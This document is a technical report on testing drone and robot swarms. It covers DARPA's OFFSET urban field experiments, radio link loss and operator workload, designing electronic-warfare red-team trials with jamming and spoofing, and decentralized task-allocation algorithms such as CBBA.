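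## Running hundreds of vehicles in a mock town: OFFSET

DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program sent swarms of drones and ground robots through mock towns where the US military trains for urban combat. The last of these towns was about 305 meters across, not much bigger than the Indian test area, but its buildings repeatedly broke radio links even without jamming. OFFSET therefore provides evidence about accidental link loss in large groups of real vehicles, but much less about how the vehicles behaved while cut off, because the losses were unscheduled and one team's logs had gaps where contact failed.

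### Two teams, five sprints and six field experiments

DARPA picked two teams, called integrators, to build complete swarms that one person could command. Northrop Grumman led one, and Raytheon BBN led the other with Oregon State University and the company SIFT. In both systems, a person orders a tactic, such as searching the outside of a building, and software turns the order into tasks for individual vehicles.

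Companies and university groups, called sprinters, added capabilities in five short projects, called sprints, on themes such as hardware and virtual testing. According to Taranta and colleagues, Sentien Robotics contributed a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones. The Michigan Tech Research Institute simulated a sensor that maps rooms through walls, and real drones collected the simulated data by flying around physical buildings. Sprinters could try an idea on a large swarm without building one, but their results also depended on the integrator's vehicles and radios.

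The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy laboratory, ran the field experiments, roughly one every six months.

| Experiment | Date | Site | What Northrop Grumman set out to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 2018 | New York City, indoors | Basic robot software |
| 1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Several vehicles under one command interface |
| 2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Scouting, with tablet and virtual-reality control |
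| 3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Large-scale networking |
| 4 | June 2020 (sources differ) | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Improved tactics |
| 5 | Cancelled because of COVID-19 | – | – |
| 6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | The full-scale swarm |

BBN's fleet grew from at most 55 drones and 30 ground robots at the third experiment to 139 drones and 44 ground robots at the last (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). The town also changed each time, and the later scenarios had more hazards. So a better result at a later experiment could come from better software, more vehicles or an easier town.

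### A town full of coded tags

In the Fort Campbell scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponized contagion somewhere in the town, and friendly forces held the town's southern edge. The swarm had to scout the town, isolate the main targets, raid buildings and seize key ground. A run could last 3.5 hours. BBN's drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes per battery, so keeping one in the air for a run of that length would take 11 to 21 batteries, which people had to change by hand.

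The organizers put up 1,901 coded tags, printed patterns that a camera reads much like a barcode. The tags stood for bombs, enemy fighters, civilians, medics, building names and pieces of intelligence. Some had a wired computer beside them with a Bluetooth transmitter, and each vehicle carried a Bluetooth transmitter to represent its equipment. A meeting between a vehicle and a bomb went roughly like this:

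1. From a distance, the vehicle's camera reads the large outer tag, which identifies only a general type, such as "object".
2. Closer in, the camera reads a smaller tag nested inside it, which identifies the object as a bomb.
3. Within Bluetooth range, a vehicle with the right simulated equipment can disarm the bomb, but the bomb may disable the vehicle first.
4. A disabled vehicle stops its task but can still move. In BBN's swarm, a ground robot then drove to a medic if the swarm had found one, and a drone flew back to the launch area.

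The scenario rewarded cooperation because some hazards required several vehicles with different equipment to act at the same time. It also disabled so many of BBN's vehicles that the organizers added a mobile medic, a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and reactivated the drones there.

Bluetooth worked separately from the swarm's own network, so a bomb could disable a drone that was already out of contact. The commander might not find out until the drone flew home.

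The tags made recognition much easier than it would be in a real town. Finding most of them shows that a swarm's cameras reached the right places, but not that the swarm could tell a fighter from a civilian.

### Brought, staged and flown

The two teams brought 457 vehicles to Fort Campbell but never used them all at once. Some stayed in reserve or under repair. Others never left the launch area or failed to carry out their assigned tasks.

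| | Northrop Grumman | Raytheon BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Brought | 274 (158 quadcopters, 19 fixed-wing drones, 97 ground robots) | 183 (139 drones, 44 ground robots) |
| Staged for one mission | No separate figure | 91 on November 16 |
| Deployed | 174 at the same time (84 drones, 90 ground robots) | 74 in the first 35 minutes of that mission |

In the last row, Northrop Grumman's figure is the number of vehicles in use at one moment, while BBN's 74 is the number of different real vehicles deployed over 35 minutes, many of them more than once. BBN's figure doesn't show how many were in use at the same time.

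Adams and colleagues also report that the commander deployed 103 different vehicles that day after adding 30 virtual ones. Since only 91 real vehicles were in the launch area, at least 12 of the 103 must have been virtual. BBN's largest swarm, of 140 real and 60 virtual vehicles, operated two days later, but two commanders shared control of it.

One operator entered all the commands for Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles, which Taranta and colleagues treat as proof that one person can control more than 150. But a commander made the plan, an engineer monitored the vehicles' health, a field officer managed the launch area, and eight or nine people helped with launching and safety. Counting all 12 or 13 people, the ratio was about 14 vehicles per person. Safety and repairs may require fewer people as the technology matures, but for now a unit that planned on one soldier per 150 vehicles would have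 far too few people.

In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 tagged items in the first 20 minutes, according to the organizers' recording software. That is 32% of the number of tags, but not necessarily 32% of the hazards, because a single box could carry five tags. Taranta and colleagues don't compare this result with a smaller swarm or with fixed routes, so the benefit of using 100 vehicles is unclear.

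Sensor and position errors usually kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so Northrop Grumman took part mainly in the scouting phase. Its swarm could keep operating for the full 3.5 hours, but that result comes mostly from scouting rather than a raid.

### What a building did to each network

BBN's vehicles communicated over LTE, the technology used by 4G mobile phones, and needed a clear line of sight to a base station. Brown and Adams explain that each vehicle sent its position to a central program, the dispatcher, which passed it on to the other vehicles and the commander. A drone that flew behind a building lost contact with all of them. Even two drones side by side behind the same building could not exchange messages.

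Each drone planned its path on board, so it could probably continue a task it had already received. But it could not get a new task or learn where the other vehicles had gone, and Taranta and colleagues note that this raised the risk of collisions.

An LTE network like this one cannot reproduce the partition in the ridge search. With the base station west of the ridge, aircraft 1 to 3 would stay connected, but 4, 5 and 6 would be cut off from one another instead of forming a group. A trial on such a network can test how individual vehicles behave when isolated, but not how a separated group works together.

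Northrop Grumman began with a similar design, using Wi-Fi and fixed access points. Before each mission, the crew had to survey the site and find power for the access points, and the concrete buildings still caused large dead zones. The team then bought mesh radios, so a vehicle behind a building could reach the others through another vehicle at the corner.

| Situation | BBN's LTE network | Northrop Grumman's mesh |
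|---|---|---|
| One vehicle behind a building, no neighbor in range | Cut off from everyone | Cut off from everyone |
| One vehicle behind a building, a neighbor at the corner | Cut off from everyone | In contact through the neighbor |
| Two vehicles behind the same building | Each cut off from the other | In contact with each other |
| Ground equipment fails | All vehicles lose contact | Vehicles still reach each other |

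The robots' standard messaging software broke down on the mesh beyond a few tens of vehicles, because so many radios transmitting at once caused many messages to be lost and re-sent. Northrop Grumman replaced it with software that addresses a message to a whole group. A message to 200 vehicles then needs one transmission and a few relays, instead of 200 separate transmissions.

The new software also sent less important messages only once, even though some would be lost. It numbered the important ones so that a receiver could detect a gap and request the missing message. These requests probably work well for brief losses, but during a long one they add traffic to a network that is already losing messages.

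Northrop Grumman's emergency command, which makes every drone land immediately, used a separate channel in the same 2.4 GHz band as all the mesh radios, so jamming the whole band could block the command too.

Neither team published a matched comparison of the two networks. The teams' vehicles, tactics and software all differed, so a better mission result for one swarm would not show that its radios were better. For a fair test, the same vehicles could carry both kinds of radio along the same streets while each radio logged the messages it received.

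### Taking tasks through other vehicles

A mesh can relay an order through other vehicles, but in Northrop Grumman's usual system the order still had to come from a central program. The program announced a task, and each vehicle replied with a bid based on its distance, battery, health and a few other factors. The program then chose the vehicles and sent them their assignments. A vehicle that the program couldn't reach, directly or through others, received no work. If the program failed, the whole swarm could receive no new orders, even with every radio working.

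Heron Systems, one of the sprinters, replaced this arrangement with a decentralized auction and demonstrated it with Northrop Grumman's system at Fort Benning. The vehicles assigned tasks among themselves, so a vehicle out of direct contact with the command station could still take a task through its neighbors. Taranta and colleagues describe this as a way to keep a mission going, but they don't report how many vehicles, tasks or lost links the demonstration involved.

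If the mesh has a working route to the command station, either the auction or the central program can give a task to a vehicle behind a building. Testers would learn more by switching off the command station after it has announced ten tasks, then disabling a vehicle that holds one of them. Another vehicle should take over that task under the auction, but none would under the central program.

Northrop Grumman still kept central assignment as its normal method. Central assignment made clear which vehicles would take each task and kept network traffic down, which was important with 200 radios on the same bands. The team recognized that relying on a single copy of its tasking program was a weakness, so it planned to put the program on the vehicles later.

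Other researchers tried decentralized control at the third field experiment. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), an operator marks the areas that matter, and each vehicle keeps adjusting its path so that the swarm spends more time in those areas. The vehicles coordinate by exchanging messages, but even in the worst case, each should do as well as a single vehicle searching alone. The operator doesn't have to reassign a lost vehicle's work, though vehicles that can't exchange messages may search the same place.

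### How hard the commander worked

During the final experiment, Adams and colleagues measured the workload of BBN's two swarm commanders, who usually took turns. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or above counting as overload. The researchers also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

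Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) were in overload. The paper reports 3.19%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the commanders spent about 31 minutes in overload.

Much of the commander's overload occurred while visitors were watching. On November 16, 16.2% of estimates were in overload while visitors watched BBN launch as many vehicles as possible, compared with 4.7% after most of the visitors left. The longest period of overload, later in the same shift, lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. A drone with a 15-minute battery would use nearly a quarter of its charge in that time while it waited for an order.

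The 3.1% is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in an average value for visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress can also raise heart and breathing rates, so some of the overload on visitors' day may have been nerves. The more than 12,000 estimates came from only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system, so ordinary soldiers could find the work harder.

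Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. One of these shifts had the highest share of overload in the study, at 9.5%, so virtual vehicles alone can evidently overload a commander. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought. The usual causes of overload were creating several new tactics or checking which vehicles in the launch area were available.

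In a formula that Taranta and colleagues cite, the number of robots one person can manage is the time a robot can go without attention plus the time needed to instruct it, all divided by the instruction time. If a group of five drones can work alone for nine minutes and takes one minute to instruct, a commander can manage ten groups, or 50 drones. If poor links force the commander to check each group after four minutes instead of nine, the limit falls to five groups, or 25 drones.

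BBN's experience on November 17 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The LTE network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half of a shift, and 6.1% of the commander's workload estimates were in overload, about twice the study's average. But the wind was also the strongest BBN had flown in, with gusts of 28 miles per hour, and the commander's software crashed. Paired runs could isolate the effect of the links if the number of vehicles stayed constant, since changing it may also affect workload. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines that question.

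### What the logs missed

BBN's system did not log a vehicle's telemetry while the vehicle was out of contact with the dispatcher, and intermittent contact could also leave gaps. A drone might appear in the log beside a building at minute 10 and over the launch area at minute 14, with nothing in between. The log would look the same whether the drone had finished its search, hovered in front of an obstacle, or met a bomb and flown home.

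Missing records can also make a swarm seem to perform better than it did. Suppose 20 drones each fly for ten minutes, a total of 200 drone-minutes, and the log covers 180 of them. If it shows nine drone-minutes with a drone's path blocked, the rate is 5%. But drones that can't learn their neighbors' positions may be blocked more often. If they were blocked for ten of the 20 unrecorded drone-minutes, the true rate would be 9.5%.

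Brown and Adams chose a shift without an LTE outage for their published analysis of congestion among drones. This was sensible, because an outage would have left gaps in the data and added another cause of delay. But their results can't show whether congestion gets worse when the network fails.

The outages on November 17 showed how fragile the LTE network was, but they also didn't show how a swarm already in the air would cope without it. Each time the network restarted, the crew had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle too, and no vehicles left the launch area early in the shift.

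During the joint shifts at the end of the experiment, Northrop Grumman and BBN ran their swarms at the same time in separate halves of the town, and the logs mixed the two teams' telemetry. An analyst who treated those logs as one swarm's record would combine vehicles that used different radios and took orders from different people. Labeling every entry with its team and network would have prevented this.

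A recorder on each vehicle could fill the gaps left by lost links, as long as the crew recovers the vehicle and its clock matches the others. The tagged hazards could provide a second record, because their computers were on a wired network and could log a nearby vehicle's Bluetooth signal even when its LTE link was down. With 136 of these computers in the town, testers could reconstruct at least part of a disconnected vehicle's route and compare it with the vehicle's own log.

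## Setting an electronic-warfare red team against the swarm

Unlike the buildings that broke radio links at Fort Campbell, an enemy jamming crew can choose when to jam, watch how the drones respond, and try something else on the next flight. In a trial, a red team plays that enemy and adapts its methods to the system under test.

Switching a radio off is a weaker test than using a red team, mainly because the outage is unrelated to what the drones are doing. In a hypothetical 30-minute mission, six aircraft renegotiate their tasks from minute 10 to minute 12, and the mission fails if they lose contact then. A five-minute outage that starts at a random time in the first 25 minutes overlaps the negotiation if it starts between minutes 5 and 12, so random outages would spoil 28% of missions. A red team that has learned to recognize the negotiation could spoil nearly all of them, even with outages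 of the same length and no change to the drones' software.

Jamming also differs from switching off the radio because it often lets some messages through, so the software has to decide whether to keep using a poor channel or abandon it. A jammed aircraft may keep calling teammates it can't hear, and the red team can use those calls to locate it. An aircraft with its radio off wouldn't send them.

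### Lost messages, wrong positions and false messages

Jamming overpowers or confuses a radio or data transmission, as Bodine explains in *Northern Strike Brings Electromagnetic Warfare to the Front Lines* (2025). It can disrupt the swarm's messages or satellite navigation. Spoofing feeds a navigation receiver false signals, so that it calculates a wrong position instead of none. An adversary may also send false messages that appear to come from another drone in the swarm.

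| Interference | What an aircraft can notice | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed links | Expected messages stop arriving | Records go out of date |
| Jammed satellite navigation | The receiver reports no position | Positions grow less accurate, and the software can allow for it |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | Possibly nothing | Reports look precise but describe the wrong place |
| False messages | Possibly nothing | Aircraft act on claims or sightings that no teammate made |

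In the ridge search, an aircraft with a spoofed position one cell too far east would report searching the cell east of the one it actually searched. All six world models would match and no message would be missing, but the reported cell would remain unsearched. Similarly, a false claim to the truck could stop every aircraft from inspecting it. To detect either failure, testers have to compare the team's records with the ground-truth log, because counting lost messages won't reveal it. They have to keep comparing them after an outage, since false entries can spread when groups reconnect.

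Testers can study spoofing and false messages without transmitting anything. They could insert false messages where CODE's White Force Network inserted false positions. This would show how the software handles a forged message, but not whether the radio's security would have blocked it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual for testing against physical, cyber and electronic attack, requires reports on cyber tests to list all such simulated steps. These steps include "white cards", which referees use to tell participants to treat something as having happened.

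### Jamming power and signal power

Whether a message gets through a jammer depends largely on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the jamming power that reaches the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance. If the antennas are alike and both transmitters use the same band, the ratio is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the sending aircraft, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 4 is about 6 dB.

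For example, three aircraft might be in a line, 2, 4 and 8 kilometers from a jammer with four times the power of their radios. Their receivers can tolerate a jamming-to-signal ratio of up to 2.

| Message | Distance between aircraft | Receiver's distance from jammer | J/S | Arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near to middle | 2 km | 4 km | 1 | Yes |
| Middle to far | 4 km | 8 km | 1 | Yes |
| Near to far | 6 km | 8 km | 2.25 | Only through the middle aircraft |
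| Middle to near | 2 km | 2 km | 4 | No |
| Far to middle | 4 km | 4 km | 4 | No |
| Far to near | 6 km | 2 km | 36 | No |

Messages travel only away from the jammer. The farthest aircraft can receive everything its teammates find, while the nearest receives nothing and may repeat work the others have finished. A report that the team flew "with the jammer on" would omit that the jammer affected each aircraft differently.

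Testers can't work out the signal and jamming conditions at each aircraft from a map. When an aircraft banks, its antenna may point away from a teammate and toward the jammer, and a hill may shield one aircraft but not the next. Each aircraft should therefore record the signal strength, the background noise, the state of its navigation receiver and the serial number of every message it receives. Testers can then group the results by the jamming that reached each aircraft instead of by the jammer's setting.

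If the jamming affects GPS, the recorder also needs a position and a clock from another source, such as the range's tracking radar. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has reported shortfalls in test ranges' ability to collect reliable time and position data from participating platforms. It also called for better monitoring of the data links between participants and more realistic simulated electronic warfare.

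### From quiet flights to a red team that learns

The campaign should start with baseline flights, with the jammers in place but not transmitting. The testers should then check that the jammers work by placing a radio known to be vulnerable to jamming near the flight area. If that radio keeps working during jamming, the test hasn't shown that the swarm can resist jamming, even if the swarm keeps its links.

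The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, set an electronic-warfare red team against drones at a trial in Alaska in June 2025. During baseline flights on the first day, the jammers had less effect than DIU had hoped, according to C4ISRNET. Much of the equipment was more than 20 years old, and the Army had bought it to counter threats in Iraq and Afghanistan.

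Next, the testers run scripted interference, applying one kind at a time and raising it in steps until the links fail, then lowering it until they return. The levels at which links fail and return may differ, because a radio can need a cleaner signal to start a connection than to keep one. The Defense Department's manual describes tests under agreed conditions as cooperative and calls for measuring the jamming-to-signal ratio at which harm begins and how long the harm takes to appear. Scripted runs also allow the fairest comparison of two software versions, because both face the same interference.

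The red team can choose its own attacks only after that. The manual defines an adversarial test as one in which people emulate an enemy while the unit carries out its mission. After each run, the red team studies what happened and changes its plan. Before the next run, it should write down what it will do and what it expects, for example that the swarm will split by minute 12. Otherwise it can easily claim afterwards that it intended any failure that occurred. The manual requires the test plan to give the target and intended effect of each kind of attack, and to explain how attackers' logs or other records will verify it. Those logs should include attempts that had no effect.

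The drone software should stay the same while the red team learns. In Alaska, DIU wanted companies to come back the next day with better solutions, while the jamming crews were also improving and changing their methods. That is a good way to develop equipment, but if the drones did better on the second day, nobody can tell from the results whether they had improved or the interference was easier.

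Results from the learning runs can't give an ordinary failure rate either, because each run depends on the ones before it. If the red team finds an effective plan in its eighth run, testers can fly that plan unchanged in 20 new scenarios, each paired with a quiet run, to measure how much damage it does. After the developers change the software, testers can repeat the plan to check whether the repair works. The red team should then be free to change its plan again, because a repair may create a new weakness.

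### What the red team may know

A red team that knows nothing about the swarm may miss faults that an enemy would find in a week. If it has the full design documents, it may find faults that a real enemy would need years to discover. According to the manual, operational testers should represent both the most likely and the most dangerous courses of action that intelligence supports. Testers could begin a trial with a red team that knows only what it can learn by listening, then give it the swarm's manuals, and then the software.

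The steps also show how much the swarm's protection depends on secrecy. If the drones complete 16 of 20 missions against a red team that can only listen, but nine of 20 against one that has the manuals, an enemy that captures a single drone could gain a large advantage. At every step, the red team should not see the ground-truth log or the range's live display, since an enemy would have neither. The drones' operators shouldn't know when the interference will start.

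The white force referees the exercise, and its rules for counting losses have to cover cases where safety measures prevented a real one. If a false position would have taken an aircraft into a hill, the referee should record the aircraft as lost even though the autopilot kept it flying safely. Referees also have to track participants that return. At a two-week exercise in Germany in 2026, observers ruled a vehicle destroyed if a Ukrainian drone hovered over it long enough, and the vehicles "died" so quickly that they had to re-enter the exercise, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026). A drone that re-enters should count as one loss and one new aircraft. Otherwise, a team that loses ten drones could appear to finish with all of them.

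The same exercise shows why one day of testing against a new opponent is not enough. As the exercise went on, the US troops improved their camouflage, spread out and used electronic countermeasures against the drones. A swarm's best result may therefore come on the first day, before the opponent adapts.

### Permission, the safety link and when to stop

Jamming can affect people far outside the test. In the United States, testers need approval for anything that interferes with GPS or communications, under rules from the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission, according to C4ISRNET. One example in the manual is GPS jamming from an aircraft, which could degrade navigation for nearby airliners. A permit may limit the frequencies, power and hours, and the results then apply only within those limits. Testers can use cables, shielded rooms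 or the simulated jamming described earlier for effects that the permit rules out.

The safety pilot's link needs a frequency outside the bands the red team may jam, so that it keeps working throughout every run. Testers should check the link before the mission with the jammers at full permitted power. The jammers should also switch off automatically unless the safety officer keeps renewing permission, so that jamming stops if the officer can't reach the red team.

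A working safety link may not be enough if spoofing gives the aircraft a false position. A lost-link procedure that sends a drone home by GPS could then take it to the wrong place, so the autopilot needs a position source that spoofing can't affect.

The safety officer should stop a run if an aircraft crosses the boundary, the safety link falls below a set quality, or someone outside the range reports interference. A stop caused by the red team's interference counts as a mission failure, because leaving out every stopped run would remove some of the red team's greatest successes from the score. If a thunderstorm caused the stop, the testers should repeat the run instead of counting it as a failure.

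Testers should decide beforehand when to end the whole campaign, because stopping after the first good day or the first disaster would bias the results toward whichever side had just done well. They could stop once the red team has flown ten runs without finding a new kind of failure. By the arithmetic used for successful runs, the chance of finding one in another such run could still be as high as 26%.

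### Scoring the damage and the recovery

Mission loss is the drop in performance from the baseline, divided by the baseline. If a swarm searches 24 cells without red-team interference and 13 with it, its mission loss is 46%. The score should include the resources the red team used, because a 46% loss to one jammer is much worse than the same loss to ten.

Recovery time depends on which event testers count as recovery. Suppose jamming starts at minute 10, the drone team changes channel at 11:30, its links return at 11:50, and it gets back to its usual search rate at minute 14. The radios recovered in 1 minute and 50 seconds and the mission in four minutes. The manual calls for measuring the time needed to activate the right protection, the time needed to recover, and how well the system works afterwards. If the team never recovers in three runs out of ten, testers can still report the median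 of all ten by counting the three failures as longer than any recovery.

The manual also calls for checking whether defensive actions harmed the operation, which for a drone team include attempts to reconnect. Raising a radio's power tenfold cuts the jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver to a tenth, but in open air a listener can then detect the aircraft from about 3.2 times as far away (√10), over ten times the area. Climbing to find a teammate may restore a link but also expose the aircraft to more jammers.

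Testers can measure the balance by flying with the reconnection behavior switched on and off. In this invented example, the figures are the average number of cells searched out of 24:

| Condition | Reconnection off | Reconnection on |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 24 | 24 |
| Scripted jamming | 17 | 20 |
| Red team | 16 | 13 |

Reconnecting gains three cells against scripted jamming but loses three against the red team, perhaps because the aircraft always meet at the same place and the red team has learned to wait there. A trial with only scripted jamming would have led testers to choose the wrong setting for use against a capable enemy. For a fair comparison, the red team needs equal practice against both versions. Logs of when the red team detected each aircraft would help show whether exposure caused the difference.

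### What recent trials tested

DIU began looking for a test site in the summer of 2024. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, ranked Ukraine first, but DIU could not get political approval. Other countries had flight and spectrum restrictions similar to those in the United States. DIU chose a range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, in a sparsely populated area with almost 21 hours of daylight in late June.

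The four-day trial tested the resistance of individual drones, rather than a swarm, to interference. Two companies, AV and Dragoon, brought attack drones meant to reach targets despite jamming. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that one AV drone repeatedly failed to find its target while jammed and crashed into a hill. Neither company's system performed well under electronic attack, though both were hitting closer to their targets by the end. By the end of the second day, the jamming crews had switched from control links to satellite navigation, which suited their old equipment better, so the trial provides less evidence about control links. Emeneker said the effects of jamming and software bugs were hard to separate without analyzing the data. Onboard records of the jamming each drone received would help separate them.

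Project Flytrap, a series of US Army exercises, mainly tests defenses against drones. *Defeating the Swarm* (U.S. Department of War, 2026) reports that its fifth major round began in Lithuania on April 30, 2026, and tested more than 50 industry technologies against a live opposing force. Military Times reports that the scenarios included drone swarms and jamming, and that troops collected data on over 20 systems. These conditions were closer to combat than those of the November 2025 round, which Defense One (2026) lists among recent tests that left out the electromagnetic effects used against drones. But neither account of the 2026 round reports how well a swarm kept working under jamming, so Flytrap is weak evidence that swarms can resist it.

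The British Army's trial of a radio-wave weapon has the same limitation. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) quotes a government statement that the weapon hit several drones at once with almost immediate effect, but success against target drones doesn't show how a drone team built to resist interference would fare. Counter-drone trials could provide some of that evidence at low cost if the attacking drones carried recorders and also flew the same mission with the weapons off.

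In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight with Shield AI in which uncrewed aircraft detected and analyzed electronic threats, shared the data, and rerouted trailing aircraft through a safe zone without human input. In March, L3Harris (2026) had reported a simulated version and plans to use real transmitters in flight. The flight tested whether the aircraft could avoid a threat, but the company does not report any jamming of the team's own links, even though the rerouting depended on data passing between parts of the system. A run that blocked the warning would show whether the trailing aircraft could still find the safe route, or would at least slow down and look for one.

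The US Navy's Silent Swarm exercises on Lake Huron come nearer to a contest between two adapting sides. In 2025, companies, universities and military groups used swarms to "attack" and "defend" locations, and both sides collected data on which technologies gave an advantage, according to DVIDS. The War Zone's *Fiber Optic FPV Drones Featured In Navy Electronic Warfare Exercise* reports that one participant was a drone controlled through an optical fiber. It has no radio control link to jam, which would make it a useful comparison for radio-controlled drones. The 2026 exercise, from July 13 to 24, was meant to improve resilience in the radio spectrum. According to the State of Michigan's *U.S. Navy Silent Swarm 26 Exercise to get underway at Michigan NADWC* (2026), the military's frequencies would not interfere with others in the area, and crewed vessels would stay near the uncrewed craft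 for control and safety. These public accounts give no scores, so they don't show how much interference any swarm withstood.

Companies may now find it easier to run such tests. In August 2026, the Army opened four US ranges to private industry and said it was working with partners to open another in Morocco, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). Companies don't need an existing government contract to apply. The Army also scheduled a test event with electronic warfare like that in Ukraine for the week of September 13 at Camp Grayling, Michigan, and expected to hold one every quarter. A company could do its baseline and scripted runs at one event, then bring the same software to a later one to face the red team.

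## Scoring how well the team divides its tasks

A swarm that searches 13 cells instead of 24 under jamming may have lost half its aircraft, or its aircraft may have searched some cells twice and missed others. Testers can't distinguish these causes by the number of cells alone, so they also need to score task allocation, the process that decides which vehicle does which task and in what order.

### Bidding for a bundle of tasks

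Aircraft can agree on a common picture of the situation before each works out a plan from it, but this takes time and a lot of data. They can also hold an auction, which works even if their pictures differ, but then every bid has to reach the auctioneer. That is how Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain the appeal of combining the two methods. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did so in the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which has no auctioneer:

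1. Each aircraft picks the task that would add most to its own score and puts it in its bundle, the ordered list of future tasks it has claimed. It keeps adding tasks until the bundle is full or no other task is worth claiming. Its bid for a task is the amount that the task adds to its score.
2. It sends its neighbors the highest bid it has on record for each task and the name of the bidder.
3. The highest bid for each task wins, and a fixed rule, such as the lowest aircraft number, breaks ties.
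4. An aircraft that has lost a task removes it and all later tasks from its bundle, then goes back to step 1.

Suppose two aircraft share three tasks, A, B and C, each worth 30 points minus the minutes an aircraft takes to reach it. Aircraft 1 could reach A after 4 minutes, then B after 9 and C after 15. Aircraft 2 could reach B after 6 minutes, then A after 11 and C after 17.

| Step | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |
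|---|---|---|
| First bids | A 26, B 21, C 15 | B 24, A 19, C 13 |
| After the first exchange | Keeps A, drops B and C | Keeps B, drops A and C |
| Second bids | A 26, C 20 | B 24, C 18 |
| After the second exchange | Keeps A and C | Keeps B, drops C |

Aircraft 1 drops C after the first exchange even though it made the higher bid, because that bid assumed a detour through B. It would arrive after 10 minutes if it flew straight from A to C, so its new bid is 20. Aircraft 2 also raises its bid for C, since it no longer has to visit A first. If the aircraft had kept their old bids, they would have compared routes that neither was going to fly.

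CBBA is guaranteed to produce a conflict-free plan only under certain conditions. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) lists a fixed network that connects the whole team, synchronized rounds of communication, and scores with diminishing marginal gain. Diminishing marginal gain means that a task's value does not rise when an aircraft takes on other tasks first (*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation*, 2024). Under these conditions, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of tasks times the network's diameter, which is the most hops a message needs between any two aircraft. With ten tasks and six aircraft all in range of one another, the limit is 10 rounds. If the six are in a line and each can reach only its immediate neighbors, the diameter is five and the limit is 50 rounds.

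A partitioned team does not meet the conditions. Each group can settle on its own plan, but nothing prevents the plans from overlapping. The theory also allows some networks whose links change over time, according to *CC-OPI* (2026), but plan quality drops substantially if the aircraft communicate too little.

The scoring rule can also violate the conditions. If bids depend only on added distance, a task next to B might add ten kilometers to an empty route but only one to a route that already goes to B, so the task's value rises once B is on the route. Even when all the conditions hold, a conflict-free plan can be poor. CBBA guarantees at least half of the best possible total score, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

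### Two owners or none

If aircraft 2 in the example never receives aircraft 1's bid of 20 for C, it keeps the task because its own bid of 18 is the highest it has on record. Aircraft 1 has received the bid of 18 and also keeps the task, because its own bid is higher. Both fly to C, although each is following the rules.

A lost message can also leave a task with no owner. Suppose the second exchange succeeds, but aircraft 1 then runs low on battery and gives up C. If the message announcing this is lost, aircraft 2 still has a bid of 20 from aircraft 1 on record, so it doesn't bid 18. No aircraft goes to C unless aircraft 2 later gets an update or has a rule that old claims expire. Lott and Honary cite earlier studies of CBBA's asynchronous version on lossy networks that found both duplicate and unassigned tasks.

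The asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets aircraft exchange bids without waiting for synchronized rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda et al., 2011) extends it to better suit real-time use. Each bid carries a timestamp, so a receiver can tell an old bid from a new one.

How long either fault lasts depends on how often the aircraft resend their bids. If they send their full list of bids in every round, the next message may correct the error. The *Grouping Auction-Consensus* paper reports that an event-driven version of CBBA, which sends bids only when they change, cut communication by 52% with equally good plans. But the proof that this version converges assumes a fixed, connected network. On a poor link, the repeat messages it omits could have replaced lost ones.

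### Other ways to agree

Performance Impact (PI) also uses bundles, but a task goes to the aircraft whose route it lengthens least. An aircraft that loses a task removes only that one and recalculates how much each remaining task lengthens its route. In the example, aircraft 1 would have kept its claim to C after losing B, which would have disrupted its plan less.

In Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC), each aircraft plans for itself and for the teammates whose behavior it can estimate, keeps only its own part of the plan, and exchanges claims to settle conflicts. A lost message does less harm when the aircraft has predicted its teammates correctly. If a teammate repeatedly departs from the predictions, the aircraft temporarily stops planning for that teammate but still respects its claims.

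In Hungarian matching, named after a standard method for finding the optimal assignment, each aircraft calculates the best plan for the whole team and carries out its own part, so the aircraft don't need to bid. If they all have the same information, they get the same plan.

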